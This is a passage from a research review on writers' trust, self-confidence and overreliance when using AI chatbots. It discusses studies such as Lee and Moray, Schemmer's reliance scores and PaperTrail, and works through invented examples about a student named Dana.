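These studies disagree less when phrasing, kind of request and delegation are considered separately. The evidence that prompting habits settle early is mainly about phrasing. A user could open every session with the same words for three years and still become much better at judging what to ask for.

What people ask for seems to depend heavily on the task. *What the submission does not show* (2026) analysed 429 prompts from 23 students who used a chatbot for three mathematics tasks. Requests to solve the problem appeared in 84% of conversations about the first task, while requests to explain a term appeared in 95% of those about the second. The same students changed their requests with the task, so these don't look like fixed personal habits. The follow-ups in real writing sessions similarly varied with the type of text.

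A change in requests over a year, like a change in trust ratings, may therefore reflect the assignments more than the writer. To find out, researchers would have to compare the same person's requests on similar tasks months apart. None of the large log studies does this for drafting, editing and reviewing, so we don't know whether writers who start by asking for edits tend to move on to asking for reviews.

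How much people delegate depends on the product as well as the person. Anthropic (2026) found that a typical conversation that produced a blog post or article in its chat and Cowork apps took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, a tool designed mainly for programmers, the typical session for a similar request contained a single human prompt. A writer who switched from the chat app to Claude Code could therefore appear to have become far more willing to delegate.

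This complicates the finding that experienced users delegate less. They may have learned that going back and forth gives better results. They may also have started using tools such as Claude Code for the tasks they were happy to delegate, and kept the chat app for those they wanted to work on themselves.

Knowing the subject can also lead people to delegate more. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that, in about 400,000 programming sessions, Claude did more work per instruction when the user knew more about the field. An expert can describe a large job precisely and spot mistakes in the result. Experience with a chatbot is different from expertise in the task, and the two could have opposite effects on delegation. A skilled essayist might ask for a complete draft because she knows what she wants and can easily fix the result.

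### Why logs don't reveal confidence or trust

None of these logs includes a measure of self-efficacy or trust, and researchers can't infer either from the prompts. Dana might ask for an edit because she doubts she could improve the paragraph herself, or because she is tired, even if she is sure she could do it. If she delegates less after a year, she may have become more confident in her own writing, less trusting of the chatbot, or more interested in her course.

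Users rarely say how they feel about a reply. Explicit praise, complaints and courtesies each appeared in only about 1–5% of the writing sessions that Mysore and colleagues studied. People restated their request much more often, possibly for different reasons. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), a study of 20 people using Microsoft's Copilot, participants frequently blamed themselves when it failed to find what they wanted, and thought a better prompt would have worked. A user who reacts this way could lose confidence in her prompting while trusting the chatbot as much as before. Another user might type the same follow-up prompt because she has begun to doubt the chatbot.

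In *Learning to Use AI for Learning* (2025), school students practised writing prompts, got better at including background information, and became more confident about using AI to learn. This is a gain in AI self-efficacy, but better prompting doesn't imply more confidence in writing.

The June report from Anthropic comes closest to filling the gap, because the company linked a survey of about 9,700 users to samples of their sessions. Of these users, 68% said they learned more with AI. Those who delegated most were about as likely as everyone else to say so, and more likely to say that AI had made their skills more valuable. But people may value their skills more because they now use them alongside Claude, and Anthropic notes that skills may erode even while people report learning more. The published results don't cover how confident people were that they could do the same work without AI.

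## When trust turns into overreliance

Psychologists studied when people hand over control to machines long before chatbots existed. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers, which they could use or override manually. Participants rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in running the plant by hand. These ratings, together with each person's general leaning for or against automation, accounted for 61–87% of the variation in how much they used the controllers. In a 1994 paper with the same title, Lee and Neville Moray wrote that people tended to use automation when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in themselves, and to work by hand otherwise.

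People don't always hand over control when they should. Lee and Moray (1992) found that before severe accidents in the simulated plant, very few operators switched to automatic control when a disturbance made manual control difficult, even when continuing by hand led to a catastrophic failure. Switching took no more keystrokes than working manually, so effort doesn't explain why they persisted.

### What the comparison predicts for writers

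Among the 302 essay writers, trust was about a point higher than confidence on average. Park and colleagues' regressions imply that this gap widened by about 0.23 points per prompt for an average writer, or just over a point in five prompts. If writers behave like plant operators, they are likely to hand over more of the work as a session goes on.

The prediction is only approximate, because the two ratings don't share a unit. Someone can completely trust a chatbot's support without wanting it to write the essay, so a gap of zero isn't a natural tipping point. Writers also have more options than plant operators, since they can ask for a paragraph and keep half of it.

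Convenience matters too. Before Dana started her essay on the congestion charge, she rated her confidence at 6 and her trust at 4, so the comparison predicts that she would write it herself. She asked for a full draft anyway because it took seconds.

Even a wide gap between a writer's trust in the chatbot and her confidence in herself shows only that she is under pressure to rely on it. If Dana doubts her spelling, trusts the chatbot's and lets it correct her essay, she is probably making a good decision. To call this overreliance, we would need evidence that she accepted changes she should have rejected, and Park and colleagues didn't count such errors.

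### Measuring whether trust is calibrated

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. They also define resolution as how finely a person's trust varies between more and less capable systems. Functional specificity, another of their terms, is how far a person trusts particular functions instead of the whole system.

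Researchers can't compare a trust rating of 6 out of 7 directly with an accuracy of 85%. A better method is to ask Dana what percentage of the chatbot's answers she expects to be right, then check how many are. The figures below are invented.

| Kind of help | Answers that are right | Dana's expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting grammar | 98% | 80% |
| Supplying references | 60% | 78% |
| Average | 79% | 79% |

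Dana underestimates the accuracy of the grammar corrections by 18 percentage points and overestimates the accuracy of the references by the same amount, so her trust looks perfectly calibrated on average. She will waste time checking commas and let false references through.

People also adjust their trust for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 187 chatbot users described how they reacted to plausible but false output. About half (49%) said it hadn't changed their trust, while 31% reported a large loss, some of them only after seeing an example in the survey. One participant trusted the information "100%" when a mistake was acceptable, but only 70–80% when it had to be correct. Adjusting trust to the stakes is a sensible way to decide what to check, but it isn't calibration in Lee and See's sense, because a chatbot doesn't become more accurate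 when a mistake matters less.

### Counting good and bad decisions

Measuring overreliance means looking at decisions. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people answer a question alone, see the AI's advice and then answer again. They count only cases where the person and the AI initially disagree and the person then sides with one of them. When the two agree from the start, nobody can tell which one the person relied on. They calculate two scores:

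relative AI reliance = right advice accepted ÷ right advice received after a wrong first answer

relative self-reliance = wrong advice resisted ÷ wrong advice received after a right first answer

Suppose Dana asks a chatbot to check the facts in her dissertation, and it changes 40 statements.

| What the chatbot did | Changes | What Dana did | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected an error | 30 | Accepted 27 | 27 ÷ 30 = 0.9 |
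| Replaced a correct claim with a false one | 10 | Resisted 4 | 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4 |

Dana relied too little on the chatbot three times and too much six times. Her acceptance rate alone (33 of 40 changes) would not show this difference.

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate overall if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Dana would have had 10 of the 40 statements right without the chatbot, and 30 if she had accepted every change. Using her own judgement, she got 27 + 4 = 31 right, so her reliance just qualifies as appropriate, even though she put six new errors into her dissertation.

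Dana would fail the test if she used a better chatbot with the same habits. If 38 of its 40 changes were right, her scores of 0.9 and 0.4 would leave her with about 35 correct statements, three fewer than if she had accepted everything. As chatbots improve, people need to become much better at recognising errors for their judgement to improve accuracy. Researchers should therefore report both scores and the overall result. They should also consider how serious the errors are, since falsely accusing someone of fraud is worse than getting a date wrong.

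### Why style and argument are harder to score

Researchers can score facts and citations this way because they can check both independently. A reader can find out whether a cited article exists and, usually, whether it supports the claim. Many grammar corrections are also clearly right or wrong.

Style usually has no right answer. If the chatbot changes "Cars are choking the city centre" to "The city centre suffers from severe congestion", Dana could reasonably keep either sentence. Arguments can contain errors, such as a contradiction or a misread statistic, but they also involve choices with no right answer, such as whether Dana discusses air quality before bus fares.

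*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer either. It also cites research in which people examined an AI's reasoning less closely when they agreed with its conclusion. Dana supports the congestion charge, so she might accept a weak argument for it more readily than a weak argument against it.

Graders could compare Dana's paragraphs before and after she accepted the chatbot's edits, without knowing which version was which. This would show whether her decisions improved the essay overall, but decisions that were matters of taste would still have no right or wrong answer.

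When a writer asks the AI for a full draft, there is no first answer to compare with the advice. Researchers could instead plant known errors in the draft and count how many the writer leaves in. Schemmer and colleagues cite evidence that deciding alone first can reduce overreliance, so their method, which asks for a first answer, may underestimate how much people overrely when they start by asking the AI.

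### Whether more trust would help

Even if high trust protects writers' confidence, as Park and colleagues suggested, it could also make them less likely to notice errors.

Schemmer and colleagues found signs of this trade-off in an experiment with 199 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI's advice was wrong for half of the reviews. People who trusted the AI more tended to accept more of its correct advice but reject less of its wrong advice. Both associations were small (standardised coefficients of 0.06 and −0.05). Participants rated their trust after judging the reviews, so some may have reported high trust because they had just accepted a lot of advice.

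Whether such a trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose greater trust leads Dana to accept all of the chatbot's correct changes but reject only 20% of its wrong ones, down from 40%.

| The chatbot's 40 changes | Correct statements at her current trust | Correct statements with more trust |
|---|---|---|
| 30 right, 10 wrong | 27 + 4 = 31 | 30 + 2 = 32 |
| 10 right, 30 wrong | 9 + 12 = 21 | 10 + 6 = 16 |

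More trust slightly improves the dissertation with the first chatbot but adds five errors with the second, no matter how much better Dana feels about her writing. Raising trust is therefore a poor goal in itself, especially since a company could do it by making replies more fluent but no more accurate.

### Confidence and critical thinking at work

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) also compare trust with self-confidence in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, their survey of 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week. (This is a different Lee from the one who studied the pasteurisation plant.) The participants described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically during 59% of them.

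People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task were less likely to report thinking critically, while those more confident in their own ability were more likely to. Confidence in evaluating the AI's output was also associated with more critical thinking. Similarly, operators in the pasteurisation experiments monitored automatic controllers more often when they didn't trust them.

The survey relies on self-reports, and someone who checks a text out of habit may not count that as critical thinking. It also doesn't establish whether confidence causes closer checking. Confident workers may examine AI output more closely, or people who examine it closely may become confident because they keep finding things to improve.

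A worker may have good reason to trust AI with a routine email, so less critical thinking isn't necessarily overreliance. Lee and colleagues also distinguish overreliance from settling for an answer that is correct but mediocre. They note that leaving AI text unedited can be a considered decision, so researchers can't measure critical thinking from the final text alone.

### Lower trust without less reliance

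If too much trust causes overreliance, showing people the weaknesses in a chatbot's answers should make them rely on it less. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary source citations with an interface that breaks a chatbot's answers and its source papers into separate claims. The interface shows which claims the papers support, which they don't, and what the answer left out.

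The 26 participants were NASA researchers and engineers. Each used both interfaces, one per task, to improve AI-written texts of about 300 words on Mars exploration. They had roughly 20 minutes for each text.

| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 | .015 |
| Reliance, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 | .313 |
| Confidence in the edited text, from 1 to 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 | .525 |
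| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | .026 |

PaperTrail lowered trust without significantly changing reliance. Over half the participants mentioned a lack of time, which slow responses made worse. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Others found the screen cluttered. Lee and See had argued that time and effort can affect whether trust translates into reliance, and this seems to be a clear example.

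However, the reliance score measures how much of the original text participants left unchanged, not how many errors they accepted. Replacing one false figure in a text of 200 counted words lowers the score by only 0.005, while rewriting a correct paragraph in a different style lowers it much more. Participants could therefore have corrected more errors with PaperTrail without a noticeable change in the score.

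The researchers also did not compare participants' trust with the accuracy of the AI's answers, so it is unclear whether the lower trust was better calibrated or just more pessimistic. They excluded 12 of the 38 people who completed the study, including some who finished quickly without interacting with the system. They had good reasons for this, but people who barely engage may rely on AI most.

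Other research also finds a loose connection between attitude and behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated willingness to rely on an AI correlated with how often they followed its advice (r = .425), but accounted for only about 18% of the variation.

### Helping people recognise errors

Several remedies aim to help writers recognise errors, and the evidence favours giving them sources they can check over explanations. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations tended to increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Verifiable sources reduced overreliance when the AI was wrong and supported appropriate reliance when it was right.

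Sources help only if people check them. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* cites research in which references raised trust even when they were invented or irrelevant, but trust fell when people checked them and found the problems. In the knowledge-worker survey, 114 of the 319 participants described comparing AI output with outside sources, but only 23 described checking the sources the AI had cited.

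A chatbot could prompt writers to open each reference before using it. The main drawback is time, since checking 20 references at three minutes each takes an hour. Dana could start with five chosen at random. If four of the 20 are false, she has about a 72% chance of finding at least one, and she would then know to check the rest. Sampling would be a reasonable compromise for a seminar essay, but not for medical advice.

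Chatbots could also signal uncertainty, for example by highlighting doubtful statements. According to Martin-Boyle and colleagues, lab studies have found that such signals can reduce overreliance and help people catch errors. But in one study, marking uncertain words often slowed people down and didn't reliably improve appropriate reliance. Reliance may not improve if people become more suspicious of everything. If Dana resisted six of the 10 wrong changes instead of four, but accepted only 24 of the 30 right ones, her total of correct decisions would fall from 31 to 30.

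Explanations have a similar weakness:

- Schemmer and colleagues highlighted the words that had influenced the AI's judgement of each hotel review. People accepted right advice more often (39% against 30%), but were no better at resisting wrong advice.
- In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which wasn't a significant difference.
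- *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people who received explanations with examples resisted wrong advice less often than people who received no explanation.

None of these experiments involved revising an essay, but a persuasive explanation of a bad edit could plausibly have the same effect. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving supporting explanations only when trust is low, on the theory that doubtful people will read them more critically. This would require tracking how much each person trusts the system at any moment.

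### Changing how writers use the chatbot

To give writers a more active part, Park and colleagues suggest steering them from asking for edits towards asking for reviews. A review can't introduce an error until the writer acts on it, which gives her a chance to think. But the review can still be wrong, and a writer who doubts herself might follow it and make a true statement false. The evidence for steering writers towards reviews is mostly an association between asking for them and recovering confidence, which doesn't establish that reviews reduce overreliance.

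The general idea of making people think before accepting AI advice has better evidence. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures such as making people wait for the AI's answer reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. But de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, notes that the benefit was greatest for people who enjoy demanding thinking. In de Jong's earlier research, people engaged with such measures when they felt able to work out the answer themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI. If writers behave similarly, those who have lost confidence will benefit least.

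Steering also takes time and limits the user's freedom somewhat. Dana may want a quick correction before a deadline, and if one chatbot keeps asking questions, she can paste her paragraph into another. De Jong points out that employers have a similar reason to choose faster tools. Offering a review alongside every edit would be less intrusive but probably less effective.

Park and colleagues also suggest showing writers their interaction history. Dana, for example, could see a short note that her last four requests were for edits and that she accepted them all unchanged. This would be easy to add and might help her notice a habit she would rather avoid. However, she couldn't judge from the note whether the edits were good, and the PaperTrail result is a reason to doubt that awareness alone would change her behavior.

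### Inferring confidence from behaviour

Park and colleagues propose using prompts, keystrokes and the amount of AI text in an essay as signs of falling confidence. A system could then offer help when those signs appear, without interrupting everyone to ask for ratings.

The signals are easy to misread because a request for an edit doesn't always come from self-doubt. Suppose that 30 of 100 writers are losing confidence, close to the proportion in the essay study. A detector that identifies 70% of them and wrongly flags 30% of the others would flag 21 writers who are losing confidence and 21 who aren't. Half of its warnings would be mistaken, and telling a confident writer that she seems to be struggling could make her doubt herself.

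A keystroke log also records abandoned sentences, long pauses and working hours. If a university or employer could see it, students might worry that asking for help would count against them, and staff might worry about their appraisals. They could avoid the tool or change how they write to look more confident. Keeping the analysis on the writer's own device and letting her turn it off would reduce this risk but not the errors.

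De Jong raises the related objection that a system that adjusts its support to people's competence has to judge that competence, which takes away some of their control over their own development. For most writers, an occasional optional question about their confidence seems preferable. Their answers would be less detailed than a keystroke log, but they would know what they had revealed.

### Losing skill with well-calibrated trust

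Even if these remedies work and Dana knows exactly when to trust the chatbot, she could still become a worse writer. The argument goes back to Bainbridge (1983), who wrote about industrial plants where operators had to take over when something abnormal happened. As Lee and colleagues summarise it, automating routine work deprives people of the practice they need to handle exceptions.

Suppose Dana's introductions usually earn 65 marks and the chatbot's earn 70. She knows this, so her trust is well calibrated, and she lets it write them. After a year without practice, her own introductions would earn only 55. Using the chatbot now looks like an even better decision because her own work has become worse. Each choice was reasonable if she wanted the best mark for that essay, but together they weakened her ability to write introductions.

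The loss could eventually affect Dana's reliance too. Recognising a weak introduction requires some of the same knowledge as writing a good one, so she may start accepting bad text she would once have rejected. Her trust, which used to be accurate, would then be hard to keep calibrated.

Losing the ability to compose an argument seems more serious than losing the ability to format references, because Dana also needs it to judge the chatbot's arguments. If the chatbot is always available, she may manage without knowing how to format references, just as most people manage without long division. Skill loss isn't inevitable, since the students of Chinese who learned to use ChatGPT for revision improved more in unaided writing than the comparison class.

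De Jong argues that measures of trust and reliance may fail to detect skill loss, and that most tests of reflection aids have lasted only one session. With repeated use, some people may start to dismiss prompts to reflect, as they do with computer security warnings. Others may come to depend on the prompts and stop questioning AI output without them. To detect either problem, researchers would have to periodically remove both the chatbot and the prompts, then test how well people write and spot errors on their own.
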